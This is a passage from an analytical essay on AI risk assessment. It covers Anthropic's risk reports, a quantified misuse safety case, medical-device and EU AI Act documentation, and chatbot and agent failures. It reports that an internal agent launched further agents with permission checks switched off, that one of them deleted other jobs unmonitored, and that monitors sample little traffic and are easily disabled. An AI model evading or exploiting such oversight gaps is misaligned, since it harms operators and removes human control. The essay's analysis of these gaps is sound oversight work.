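That is reassuring only if Sonnet 5 misses few dangerous conversations. The red-team exercises could help show whether it does, because Anthropic could compare the 378 that Sonnet 5 flagged with the number that produced harmful content. Anthropic's other reason for thinking the gap caused no harm is that most of the conversations were short. This depends on the assumption, discussed earlier, that an attacker needs help for weeks or months.

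Anthropic now assesses the risk its models posed in February as low, but it also sees "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". The February report's answer to Shostack's question "What are we working on?" was incomplete because it did not treat the contractor platforms as a place where misuse could happen. The bug bounties could not reveal this omission because testers attacked only systems where the classifiers were running.

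### From red-team hours to expected harm

A rating such as "very low" does not show how much it depends on any one piece of evidence. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) offers a way to quantify the argument. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. The developer breaks a broad claim into smaller ones that it can test, with help from threat modelling and expert review. In this paper, the broad claim is that a model with its safeguards does not raise the risk of a large-scale harm above a chosen threshold.

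The developer first has a red team measure how much effort it takes to defeat the safeguards. It then estimates how many people will attempt the harm in a year, how many of them would put in that much effort, and how much the model's help would raise those people's chance of success. Multiplying the number who would put in the effort by the increase in their chance of success and by the harm from one success gives the expected harm that the model adds each year.

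If the result is below the threshold, the developer can accept the remaining risk. Otherwise it has to strengthen the safeguards or restrict the model. The developer repeats the calculation during deployment so it can act before the risk crosses the threshold. The example allows one month to act, an arbitrary placeholder for the time a real developer would need.

The numbers in this illustration are invented. Red teamers need 100 hours on average to find a universal jailbreak. Twenty people a year try to make a weapon with a model's help, and 5% of them would persist for 100 hours. The model's help raises an attacker's chance of success by half a percentage point, and one success kills 1,000 people. The developer's threshold is 10 expected deaths a year.

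20 × 0.05 × 0.005 × 1,000 = 5 expected deaths a year.

This is an average, equivalent to one attack every 200 years that kills 1,000 people. Without safeguards, all twenty attackers would get help and the average would be 100. The developer could therefore accept the remaining risk if it trusts the inputs. The next table replaces one input at a time with a more pessimistic value.

| Input | Original value | Pessimistic value | Expected deaths a year |
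|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts a year | 20 | 60 | 15 |
| Increase in the chance of success | 0.5 percentage points | 2 percentage points | 20 |
| Deaths from one success | 1,000 | 5,000 | 25 |
| Share of attackers who get past the safeguards | 5% | 100% | 100 |

The share of attackers who get past the safeguards affects the result most. It can also change suddenly, because once someone publishes a universal jailbreak, other attackers no longer need to spend 100 hours finding one. In a real case, deaths from one successful attack might range from a handful to millions. That input would then matter more than all the others, and a red team cannot narrow its range.

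Suppose a fraction *f* of the attempts meet no working safeguard, while 5% of the other attackers still get through. The expected number of deaths is then

100 × [*f* + 0.05 × (1 − *f*)] = 5 + 95*f*.

The result reaches the threshold of 10 when *f* is about 0.053, or roughly one attempt in nineteen. A public jailbreak that worked for 19 days a year would be enough if attackers could get all the help they needed in that time. If just two of the twenty attackers could use a platform without classifiers, *f* would be 0.1 and the expected number of deaths would be 14.5. The red team's measurement of 100 hours would still be correct but would not apply to those two attackers. An eleven-month gap is also long enough for an attacker to get the prolonged help that Anthropic thinks they need.

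Frequent measurement would help with the jailbreaks, but not with the gaps in coverage. Anthropic had set a goal of having an internal method that finds at least as many serious jailbreaks as all its bug-bounty participants combined. In its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company declares the goal met in October 2026, after comparing an automated system with bounties on its biological classifiers between April and September. Anthropic can now test more often, but it cannot use a program's running time directly in the calculation, which is based on the effort of human attackers. If attackers can build or rent a similar program, they may need far fewer than 100 hours.

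Anthropic's August report also treats each part of misalignment risk as a product of the probability that the problem occurs, the expected harm if it does, and the fraction of that harm that mitigations fail to prevent. It argues for each factor in words, such as "very unlikely" or "somewhat likely to be mitigated". In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz accepts that the equation is true by definition but does not know how anyone could add up the harm. Readers can dispute individual claims, but they cannot check by arithmetic whether the overall rating follows from them.

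### The risks Anthropic carries

Anthropic rates each risk as a whole and does not mark individual threats as closed or accepted, but its arguments allow a rough division between risks it treats as controlled and risks it retains. It treats misuse through publicly known jailbreaks as controlled because it tests the classifiers and fixes the weaknesses that testers report. It also relies on its security controls to stop criminal groups, hacktivists and corporate spies from stealing a model. It retains several other risks for the reasons in this table, which draws on the accounts by rud.is and The Next Web.

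| Remaining risk | Anthropic's grounds for carrying it | Weakness in the argument |
|---|---|---|
| A state or a sophisticated insider steals a model | These attackers are outside the ASL-3 standard, and no leading developer can reliably stop them | Other developers' weakness does not make a theft less harmful |
| A group gets help with a novel weapon | The models cannot yet replace scarce human experts | Anthropic says they may still give such groups significant help |
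| An attacker hijacks an agent that is exempt from the classifiers | Thieves could already profit by hijacking agents for free computing, and no large operation has succeeded, as far as Anthropic knows | Someone who wants weapons advice needs far less computing than a thief who wants to profit from it |
| An agent inside Anthropic causes damage without anyone noticing | New controls block some dangerous behaviour, and monitors read part of the traffic | Monitoring still omits some employees and some use of sensitive systems |

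An agent has already caused damage inside Anthropic. An employee gave it an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Old instructions led it to start further agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of those agents deleted many other computing jobs. No monitor covered any of this, so Anthropic found out only from the missing jobs. It believes that agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but it has no record to confirm this.

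Elsewhere the monitors read all of some kinds of traffic and very little of others. According to rud.is, the cyber incidents that led to the higher misalignment rating all occurred in traffic that Anthropic samples at 0.2%. If an incident consists of a single exchange, the monitor has a 1 in 500 chance of reading it. If it spans 100 exchanges and the monitor samples them independently, the chance is still only about 18%:

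1 − 0.998¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.18.

Anthropic had someone from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models and their risks, red-team its monitoring for three weeks in February and March. They found several new weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has fixed. Anthropic also acknowledges that its monitors do not cover all use of agents and can be disabled in simple ways. It gives the details of these gaps only in the unredacted report, to keep them out of search engines and training data. This is sensible, but it means the public cannot judge how serious the gaps are.

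Offensive hacking has no separate section, although it affected the misalignment rating more than anything else. Mowshowitz finds the omission odd, though he understands the argument that hacking alone may not be catastrophic enough to qualify. He also criticises the misalignment section's claim that Anthropic's threat modelling is sufficient. Anthropic lists eight pathways to harm and explains why each is unlikely to succeed. Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic designed its defences for these eight, so success against them reveals little about a pathway that nobody listed, a limit that also applied to the email assistant's 300 clean attempts.

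In February, Anthropic also argued that its work, with all these risks taken together, passes "a societal cost-benefit test", because staying in business lets it do potentially beneficial things, such as making safer practices workable and informing the world about AI. The strength of this argument depends on how much good the company will do, which is harder to test than a classifier's performance.

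### Who signs the reports and who reads them

Anthropic's safety officer, chief executive, board and Long-Term Benefit Trust all have a part in signing off on decisions under the policy, as Mowshowitz explains in his second post on *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. The Trust's members have no financial stake in the company and can appoint directors to its board.

The rules are in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, which took effect on July 8. Anthropic's log of changes to the policy shows how they developed. Since April, the Trust has had the power to request an external review of a Risk Report and to approve the reviewers Anthropic selects. It had not requested a review by the time of the August report, and both Mowshowitz and The Next Web questioned that choice. In a review under the policy, the outside reviewers must together read all of the unredacted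 report, but Anthropic can give different sections to different people.

Since July, Anthropic has had to share the full report with at least 200 employees. Before then, it had to share the report with all staff who held regular security clearance. The July revision also requires the public version to show where Anthropic has removed material.

METR has reviewed parts of the reports without a request from the Trust. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) used only the internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to redact their review or stop its publication. It made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change any conclusions. For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers also received extensive non-public data. Anthropic could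 again redact non-public information, but METR had the right to disclose whether it had done so and whether the findings depended on the redacted material. That right is valuable because it allows readers to learn whether an important part of the argument is hidden.

These two reviews cover misalignment and automated research. Neither covers the chemical and biological sections, where Anthropic had to correct its own February rating.

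The company also had Mythos 5 review the misalignment section, with access to internal messages, documents and code. The 24-minute review described the section as candid but found one part too reassuring. It also objected that Anthropic had removed all details of an incident that was particularly informative about the model's behaviour. Anthropic published these criticisms and called them fair, but said it lacked the time to address them fully. The review was not independent, because Mythos 5 is Anthropic's own product, but it did alert the public to the missing incident.

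### Can Anthropic move the line?

If a company sets its own limits and judges its own models, it can relax a limit when a model comes close to it. Critics point to February 2026, when Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.0, dropped the company's earlier promise not to go ahead with a model if doing so would be dangerous. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz writes that the company no longer commits to holding back a potentially unsafe model if another developer has already released one. He argues that Anthropic broke promises people had relied on and made it harder for companies and governments to trust each other's commitments, but he credits the company with announcing the change in advance.

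Anthropic's main reason was competition. It argued that keeping the promise would not make the world safer if rivals continued regardless. In reviewing the old policy, Anthropic wrote that the ASL-3 safeguards had proved feasible and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar frameworks. But according to Mowshowitz's summary, the policy had not produced agreement about how dangerous particular models were, and governments had acted slowly. Holden Karnofsky, who argued for the rewrite within Anthropic, considers the earlier strategy of specific commitments a mistake and prefers ambitious goals. In April, Anthropic clarified that it remains free to pause development whenever it thinks this appropriate.

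The argument from competition is serious, because if one company pauses, less careful developers could end up building the most capable models. But every developer can make the same argument about the others, and all of them may then take a risk that none would have accepted alone. Being free to pause is also a poor substitute for promising to pause, because the promise matters most when the company would prefer to continue.

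Anthropic has still held models back since the change. It kept Mythos 5 from general release because of its hacking ability, and released a version called Fable 5 to the public only once it had stronger safeguards. In October, the policy advocate Nathan Calvin criticised Anthropic for abandoning the commitment, among other things. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied with a list of costly decisions that included this delay and the company's strict biological filters. Mowshowitz, who describes the exchange in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, agrees that the decisions cost Anthropic a lot. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company is also keeping a more capable model for internal use, although Mowshowitz thinks one reason could be that the model is specialised.

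The ratings also don't show that Anthropic was simply acting in its own interest. It raised the misalignment rating above the level its own arguments supported, and it corrected February's biological rating after disclosing a failure that outsiders might never have found.

The thresholds are more concerning. In May, Anthropic changed its threshold for novel weapons from AI that could "significantly help" the relevant attackers to AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. Anthropic says the new version better reflects the threat. It also says its models do not meet the new threshold but may significantly help such attackers, so they might well have crossed the old one. Mowshowitz thinks AI replacing experts is a reasonable main scenario, but worries about ignoring other routes to the same weapons.

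Anthropic revised its threshold for automated research on July 8, a week before the August report's coverage date. In the April version, the threshold was a doubling of the rate of progress in AI capabilities. The company says Claude has made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. Its measurements are weak because its best tests have become too easy for the models. METR reviewed the February report and found that Anthropic had relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its employees to conclude that Opus 4.6 could not easily do the job of an entry-level researcher. METR agreed with the August report that the risk of catastrophe was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

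Anthropic may be right about both changes, since a threshold written before anyone understood the threat can be a bad one. For a year after a revision, it could assess each model against both the old and new wording, so that readers would know whether a model was below the threshold only because the wording had changed.

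## What medical-device and EU rules require on paper

Anthropic sets its own thresholds and decides itself whether a model has crossed them. A company that wants to sell an AI-enabled medical device in the United States usually has to convince the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) first, and the FDA expects to see a threat model. The European Union's AI Act will require similar documents for high-risk AI systems, which include many medical devices as well as software that screens job applicants or loan requests. Both sets of rules require a company to analyse what could go wrong and test its controls, but they differ in who reads the analysis and what someone has to sign.

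### What goes into the FDA file

FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (February 2026) sets out the agency's current expectations. It is non-binding guidance, so manufacturers may choose another approach if it satisfies the law. But since March 2023, federal law has required applicants for a "cyber device" to submit a plan for dealing with vulnerabilities that appear after release and a list of the device's software components (a software bill of materials). Manufacturers must also maintain processes that give "reasonable assurance" of security. A cyber device contains software, can connect to the internet and could be vulnerable to attack. FDA counts a USB port as a way to connect, even if the manufacturer never meant the device to go online, so most AI-enabled devices probably qualify.

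The main document is a security risk management report. It contains the threat model, a risk assessment, the software list, an evaluation of known vulnerabilities and unfixed bugs, a description of the mitigations, and a conclusion about residual risk. It also provides traceability between the threat model, risk assessment, software list and test results. The email company's threat register has nearly the same contents in a single table.

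Manufacturers may use any method of threat modelling if they explain their choice. Their threat models should cover everything the device depends on, including hospital networks, update servers and suppliers, and every stage of the device's life up to disposal. They should also state their assumptions. FDA recommends treating the hospital network as hostile and assuming that an attacker controls it and can alter, drop or replay data, so each project doesn't have to debate how far to trust a hospital's IT department.

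The file also needs diagrams, which FDA calls views. One shows the whole system, another shows how updates reach the device, and a third covers attacks that could harm several patients at once. For example, if all the bedside monitors on one network restart together, a ward may not have enough staff to watch every patient. Further views cover each function where a security failure could affect treatment. Riskier devices need more documentation, so a thermometer that connects to nothing needs very little.

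### Why FDA sets likelihood aside

Microsoft ranks threats by impact and uses likelihood to choose the response. The FDA goes further, telling manufacturers they cannot quantify the likelihood of a security incident from past data or modelling and should instead assess exploitability, meaning how easily an attacker could use a weakness and by what technical means.

FDA's method affects which threats stay in the file. The OWASP AI Exchange points out that a patient rarely gains by fooling a program that diagnoses skin disease, which is a reason to leave the attack out. Under FDA's method the threat stays in, because exploitability does not depend on motive.

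The method also changes how manufacturers should treat ordinary bugs. Suppose a fault affects one scan in 10,000 and a hospital makes 100 scans a day. Staff would see it about once every 100 days, and the manufacturer might reasonably leave it alone. But an attacker who learned what triggers the fault could produce it on every scan.

If a penetration tester, a specialist who attacks systems with permission, can exploit a weakness today, FDA expects real attackers to find it easier to exploit over the device's life. The manufacturer should therefore assume the worst case or justify a lower rating for that whole period. It should also submit its scoring method, its criteria for accepting a risk, and its procedure for passing security risks to the separate patient-safety assessment.

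A manufacturer eager to sell can understate exploitability as well as likelihood, but an understated exploitability score is easier to disprove. If a tester breaks in within an afternoon, a rating of "very hard to exploit" is wrong. There may be no evidence against a likelihood rating of "once in ten years" until a real attack happens, and even one attack may not disprove it.

### An altered scan, followed through the file

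The following device and its figures are invented. A program reads CT scans of the head and moves suspected bleeds to the top of the radiologist's list. The radiologist reads every scan the same day, but patients at the top are seen within minutes. The threat is that someone alters a scan so that the program misses a bleed and the patient waits for hours.

| Part of the file | Entry for threat 7, the altered scan |
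|---|---|
| Threat model | An attacker on the hospital network changes a scan on its way from the scanner to the program |
| Risk assessment before controls | Easy to exploit for anyone on the network; the delay could kill the patient |
| Control | The program accepts a scan only with a valid digital signature from a registered scanner, the right patient number and a recent time |
| Software list | Version and end-of-support date of the component that opens image files |
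| Security testing | Testers alter 500 signed scans, resend 50 old ones and send damaged files; the program must reject them all |
| Residual-risk conclusion | Alteration on the network is controlled; alteration before the scanner signs the image remains |
| Plan after release | Named staff watch for flaws in the signature and image software and send out repairs |

Traceability here means that the number 7 appears in every document, so a reviewer can trace a test report back to the threat it addresses or check the threat model for threats that have no test.

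FDA's assumption about the network improves the control because it includes an attacker who can replay data. A digital signature shows that a scan came from the scanner and hasn't been changed since, but an old scan still has a valid signature when an attacker resends it. The program must therefore also check the time and the patient number. The damaged files test another attack, in which a faulty image lets the attacker take over the program.

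The signature doesn't help if the attacker controls the scanner and changes the image before it is signed. An attacker can fool an AI program with a change too slight for a radiologist to see, by calculating which pixels to adjust. Researchers call such an image an adversarial example. Suppose the testers take over a scanner and alter 200 scans that show bleeds. If the program misses 6 of the original scans and 30 of the altered ones, the attack has caused 24 extra misses, a rise of 12 percentage points in the miss rate.

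The manufacturer now has to reach its residual-risk conclusion. It rates the attack as hard to carry out because the attacker would need administrator rights on the scanner. It expects the attack to cause a delay of hours at most because the radiologist reads every scan the same day. FDA calls a risk controlled when the remaining risk of patient harm is sufficiently low, and the manufacturer could argue that this risk meets that standard.

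That argument fails if the hospital's radiologists start leaving low-priority scans until the next morning, so the manufacturer has in effect transferred part of the risk to its customer. FDA considers this appropriate only when the manufacturer knows the relevant risks, has assessed them and has told users about them. The instructions should therefore tell hospitals to read every scan the same day and explain why. The manufacturer should also consider testing whether users can do what it expects of them.

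The test reports should describe the testers' expertise and independence from the developers, as well as the scope, duration, methods and findings of the tests. If an outside firm did the work, FDA wants the firm's original report rather than a summary. The manufacturer should also explain every finding it decided not to fix and give a timetable for any fix it has postponed.

### The same scan under the EU AI Act

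The AI Act applies to any provider that places an AI system on the EU market, including providers based outside the EU, according to the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). An American company that sells its scan program in Europe therefore needs both files.

Under Article 9, the provider of a high-risk system must run a risk management process for as long as the system is in use. The provider must identify known and foreseeable risks, including those from foreseeable misuse, evaluate them, take measures against them and update the analysis with what it learns after release. These include risks to fundamental rights as well as to health and safety. The risk file for recruitment software should therefore include a tendency to rank women lower, even if no attack is involved.

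Under the Article, the provider must first eliminate or reduce risks through design, as far as technically feasible. It must then add controls for the risks it cannot eliminate, and give the people who will use the system information and, where appropriate, training. It must also test the system against metrics and thresholds set beforehand. The remaining risk from each hazard and the overall remaining risk must both be "judged to be acceptable". The Article does not specify who makes that judgement or how much risk is acceptable.

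Article 15 of the AI Act requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Where appropriate, the provider must address attacks that include poisoned training data, adversarial examples and attacks on confidentiality. The slight change to the CT scan is an adversarial example, so Article 15 covers it. A manufacturer that relied too heavily on FDA's assumption of a hostile network might use only the digital signature, which does not protect against an image altered inside the scanner.

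Article 11 requires the provider to set all this out in technical documentation before the system goes on the market. An annex lists the minimum contents, which include the design, the data, the cybersecurity measures, the risk management system, and test reports dated and signed by the people responsible. Under Article 47, the provider then signs a declaration of conformity stating that the system meets the Act's requirements. The declaration must give the signer's name and function. The provider takes responsibility for compliance by issuing the declaration, and must keep it available to the authorities for ten years.

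Often nobody outside the company reads the file before the product goes on sale. For most high-risk uses outside regulated products, such as recruitment, the provider does the assessment itself, and the authorities can ask for the documents later. Many medical devices, however, already need approval from an independent body under EU device law, and that body will also check the AI requirements.

None of these duties applies to high-risk systems yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, postponed them in July 2026. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), they will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as recruitment, credit, education and law enforcement, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products such as medical devices, toys and lifts. Both dates still stood in November 2026. Late technical standards were one reason for the delay, but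 the new dates do not depend on when the standards are published, so companies should not count on another extension.

The transitional rule gives companies a reason to launch early. A high-risk system already on the market before its compliance date comes under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards. If the scan program went on sale in July 2028, its maker could leave adversarial examples out of the file until the next major redesign. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

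### The code of practice for general-purpose models

A general-purpose model, such as the one behind a chatbot, has no single intended use for a provider to assess. The EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, which the European Commission published in July 2025, therefore starts from kinds of catastrophe. Its Safety and Security chapter is for providers of the most capable models, which the AI Act treats as posing systemic risk. Signing the code is voluntary, and following it is one way to show compliance with the Act's binding duties.

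Signatories must always consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control over AI; offensive hacking; and harmful manipulation of people. They also look for other risks their model might pose. For each risk, they write scenarios of how the harm could happen, which amounts to threat modelling. They then estimate the risk using tests, expert knowledge and modelling.

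The company then decides whether to accept the risks. It defines measurable risk tiers in advance, most of them based on what a model can do, and explains which level it will accept. It adds a safety margin because its tests may underestimate the model. It may go ahead only if it finds the risks acceptable. Otherwise it has to take further measures, such as stronger safeguards, restricted access or withdrawal, and assess the model again.

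The company must send the Commission's AI Office a model report that justifies its finding that the risks are acceptable. In the report, the company must also describe how it decided to proceed and give the foreseeable conditions under which its justification would no longer hold. For Anthropic's weapons argument, one such condition might be that attackers turn out to need help for days instead of months.

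Each company still chooses its own acceptance criteria, so the code does not prevent revisions like the one Anthropic made to its thresholds, but it gives a regulator the old and new versions to compare. The Commission has had the power to fine providers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026, as Legal 500 notes.

### Auditors in Illinois and in the White House accord

Illinois has gone further than the EU code in one respect by requiring every large developer to hire an outside auditor. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes Senate Bill 315 as the first American law with such a requirement. It applies to companies that develop the most advanced models and earned more than $500 million in the previous year. Annual audits begin on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first qualifies, whichever is later. California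 and New York have similar laws that don't require audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

The auditor checks whether the developer meets the law's requirements for a safety framework. The framework's subjects include assessment of catastrophic risks, mitigations, cybersecurity, internal governance and the company's own use of its models, according to the bill summary in LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. The law also sets rules for the auditor's competence and conflicts of interest. The developer must keep the audit report for the life of the model plus five years, as Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) explains. It must also report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it occurred.

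It is unclear how much the audit will reveal. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes a shift from documenting risk processes to showing that they operate as intended. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* presents the task more narrowly, as an audit of compliance with the framework requirements. An auditor who took the narrower view could attack no classifiers and still find that a developer had assessed its risks and followed its procedures. An audit of whether the processes work would be much more useful, but it would require auditors who can do red-team work.

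The penalties are small for companies of this size. Carahsoft, a technology reseller, summarises them as up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For a developer with $10 billion in revenue, $1 million is 0.01%. The AI Act allows providers of general-purpose models to be fined up to 3% of worldwide turnover, which would be $300 million for the same company. Only the Illinois attorney general can enforce the Illinois law, and Wilson Sonsini, a law firm, notes that it expressly rules out private lawsuits.

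The federal government has chosen a voluntary arrangement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed on 29 September 2026. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, says it covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. Each company promises to monitor its models for dangerous abilities and to stop them from hacking other systems. An internal team checks the controls, an independent auditor or evaluator checks them again, and a committee of independent directors receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

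Under the accord, the auditor assesses whether the controls "are operating as intended", according to the text reproduced in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*. This is closer to a real test than a review of procedures would be. But a control can operate as intended and still miss the threat, as the approved list did in Mandiant's GitHub test. To catch this, an auditor would have to start from the threat model and ask what each control was for.

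The accord is not a law, and according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, it creates no government-appointed auditor and sets no common method of testing. The companies will meet to agree on standards, but for now each can decide what its auditor examines. The signatories accept that it may make sense to turn these steps into law later.

### What does a signature attest?

A signature on a safety file can mean that the company followed a process, that its controls work, or that a particular person accepts the remaining risk. In the altered-scan example, the manufacturer could truthfully sign that it had written a threat model and run every planned test, even though the program missed 30 of 200 bleeds. It could also sign that the digital signature check works, since the program rejected every scan altered on the network. A hospital could not tell from either statement whether anyone had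 decided that the 24 extra misses were tolerable.

| Rules | Who signs or reports | Process followed | Controls work | Someone accepts what remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDA | Manufacturer; FDA reviews the file | Yes | Yes, with test evidence | A conclusion, but no named person |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Named signatory for the provider | Yes | Yes, on the provider's word in many cases | Only as part of a general statement of compliance |
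| EU code of practice | Company, in a report to the AI Office | Yes | Yes, with test evidence | Yes, with reasons and conditions |
| Illinois SB 315 | Independent auditor | Yes | Depends on how auditors read the law | No |
| White House accord | Independent auditor or evaluator | Partly | Yes, as the company intended them | No; directors oversee repairs |

In the United States, a manufacturer that uses the most common route to market signs a statement that its submission is truthful and accurate and omits no material fact. This makes it risky to hide the 30 missed bleeds, but the statement covers the contents of the submission, not the decision to accept the risk. That decision is recorded in the residual-risk conclusion, and FDA's list of what the report should contain does not include the name of the person who made it.

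The EU declaration names a person, but that person's one signature covers every requirement, from data quality to record-keeping. Because the system must satisfy Article 9, the signatory implicitly declares that the remaining risk is acceptable, even though they may never have seen the figure for altered scans.

The code of practice comes closest to requiring real risk acceptance because the company has to give its reasons for going ahead. Companies could easily get the same result under the other rules by adding an entry to the file for each serious remaining risk, like the one for the email assistant. For the scan program, a senior doctor in the company should probably accept the risk, because the question is how much delay a patient with a bleed can survive.

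### Does the paper make anything safer?

Many companies regard duties like these as a burden with little benefit. Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the AI Act overregulates and imposes too many requirements on high-risk systems. In her view, the Omnibus changes were "more cosmetic than real" and mainly gave Brussels more time. Small and medium-sized companies may now submit simpler technical documentation, but the Omnibus left the main requirements in place.

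Another objection, besides cost, is that a company can produce an excellent file about the wrong system. Anthropic's February risk report, for example, left out the contractor platforms, and an auditor who compared it with the company's procedures might have found nothing wrong. Engineers who know that a reviewer will read their threat model may also leave out threats they cannot answer, which weakens the analysis while making the file look better.

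A traceable file gives an outsider something to check, and some regulators can act on what they find. FDA gives the example of software that sounds alarms at a hospital's central nursing station. The manufacturer applies to sell it as equivalent to a product already on the market, but the reviewer notices that it lacks the encryption needed against a recently discovered threat. FDA may ask for more test data, and if the data are inadequate, it would probably refuse to find the two products equivalent, so the manufacturer couldn't sell the software by that route. The reviewer would have had a much harder time noticing the missing encryption without a threat model and a list of controls.

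This example is illustrative, but the US government has taken enforcement action over allegedly false security claims. In July 2025, the Department of Justice announced that Illumina, a maker of gene-sequencing machines, would pay $9.8 million to settle allegations that it had sold federal agencies systems with security weaknesses. The government alleged that Illumina lacked an adequate security programme and had falsely claimed that its software met recognised standards. The settlement did not establish that the allegations were true, but it suggests that a written security claim can become expensive when the work behind it is missing. Supporters of documentation rely on this effect.

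The case provides little evidence on whether devices with better documentation fail less often. The European rules cannot provide that evidence soon, because no authority can enforce Articles 9 and 15 against high-risk systems before December 2027. The first Illinois audits are not due until 2028. Field trials in New York and Singapore offer more direct evidence on whether threat modelling changes the controls that people choose.

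FDA is in the best position to find out whether the extra documents have made patients safer. It recommends that manufacturers report what percentage of known vulnerabilities they have repaired, how long each repair took, and how long the repair took to reach devices in use. If the agency published these figures in aggregate, researchers could compare devices from before and after March 2023, when part of the file became compulsory. Other things also changed in those years, so the comparison would not be conclusive. But if hospitals still waited as long for repairs as before, it would be hard to argue that the documents had made patients much safer.

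## Three deployments that went live with a basic risk open

The FDA and the EU want companies to write down each serious risk before they sell a product. An airline's chatbot, a hiring platform and an accounting agent each went into service with a risk that could be described in one line of a threat register, and triggering the failures took little skill. Public records do not show whether the companies had threat models. They may have had none, or a team may have listed the risk and ignored it, or a manager may have accepted it. Outsiders can see only how the live systems behaved, and in each case at least one of the three outputs of a threat model was visibly missing.

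### Air Canada's chatbot

In November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for people travelling after a death in the family. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could claim the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue. It also linked to the airline's bereavement policy, which excluded claims after travel. Moffatt bought two tickets at full price and applied for the reduction six days after buying the first. Staff then told him that the airline did not allow claims after travel.

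Moffatt took the airline to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), tribunal member Christopher Rivers found that the airline "did not take reasonable care to ensure its chatbot was accurate". He ordered it to pay 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, or $812.02 with interest and fees.

Air Canada had argued that the correct rule was on another page of its website. Rivers saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of the site against another. The airline also denied liability for information from its chatbot. Rivers thought this amounted to treating the chatbot as a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and he called it "a remarkable submission".

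Air Canada most visibly lacked a guardrail, because nothing stopped the chatbot from giving an answer that contradicted the page it linked to. The airline's defence suggests that nobody there was responsible for the chatbot either, but an argument made in a legal dispute is weak evidence of how a company assigned responsibility before launch. The tribunal's decision doesn't mention testing. Air Canada did not tell the tribunal what kind of chatbot it was, so a language model may have invented the rule, or someone may have forgotten to update a script.

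The airline knew of the fault by February 2023, when an employee admitted to Moffatt that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said the company had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot. Warnings that led to no action had far more serious consequences in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models.

### McDonald's hiring chatbot

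About 90% of McDonald's franchisees recruit through McHire, a platform run by the software company Paradox.ai, where applicants chat with a bot named Olivia. Security researchers Ian Carroll and Sam Curry examined it for a few hours in June 2025 and published their findings in *Would you like an IDOR with that?* on ian.sh. They noticed a login link for Paradox.ai's staff, tried "123456" as both username and password, and became administrators of a test restaurant.

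The test restaurant had no real applicants, but the researchers saw that the software requested each applicant's record by number. Their own test application was around number 64,185,742. When they lowered the number, the server sent them a real applicant's contact details. The server returned whichever record a user asked for without checking that the user was allowed to see it, a flaw called an insecure direct object reference (IDOR). The records also contained a token that would let someone log in as the applicant.

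Carroll and Curry claim that the flaws gave access to the personal data of more than 64 million applicants, a figure that apparently comes from the record number. In its *Responsible Security Update* (2025), Paradox.ai wrote that most of the records were not tied to a candidate and held no personal information. If so, fewer than about 32 million records held any. The researchers downloaded seven records, and five contained names, email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses. This does not refute Paradox.ai, because the seven were not a random sample, and even a random seven would include at least five records with personal details about 23% of the time if half of all records contained them.

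Carroll and Curry reported the flaws at 5:46 p.m. on June 30, and by 7:31 p.m. the password no longer worked. Paradox.ai took full responsibility, repaired the server, and announced a bug bounty and a public security contact. The researchers had been unable to find such a contact earlier. According to Communications of the ACM, McDonald's told Paradox.ai to fix the problem immediately and stressed that the researchers had viewed only five records.

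Paradox.ai is confident that no other outsider used the test account, which had been idle since 2019. This is reassuring about the password but less so about the record numbers, because it covers only that account. According to ian.sh, anyone with a McHire account and access to an inbox could have retrieved other people's data, and that would include staff at ordinary restaurants.

McHire lacked a working access check, and Paradox.ai admits that none of the penetration tests it paid for found the IDOR. The company has not published the testers' instructions, so it is unclear whether nobody asked them to check if one restaurant could read another's applications, or they checked and missed the flaw. Paradox.ai probably did not knowingly accept the risk of the old account, because it says it should have shut the account down.

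### The accounting agent

Help Net Security describes a case from Mandiant's September 2026 report in which an accounting agent, without being attacked, got stuck in a loop and made more than 15,000 expensive API calls (requests to other software) in less than an hour. The loop cost about $50,000 in cloud charges and disrupted live business transactions.

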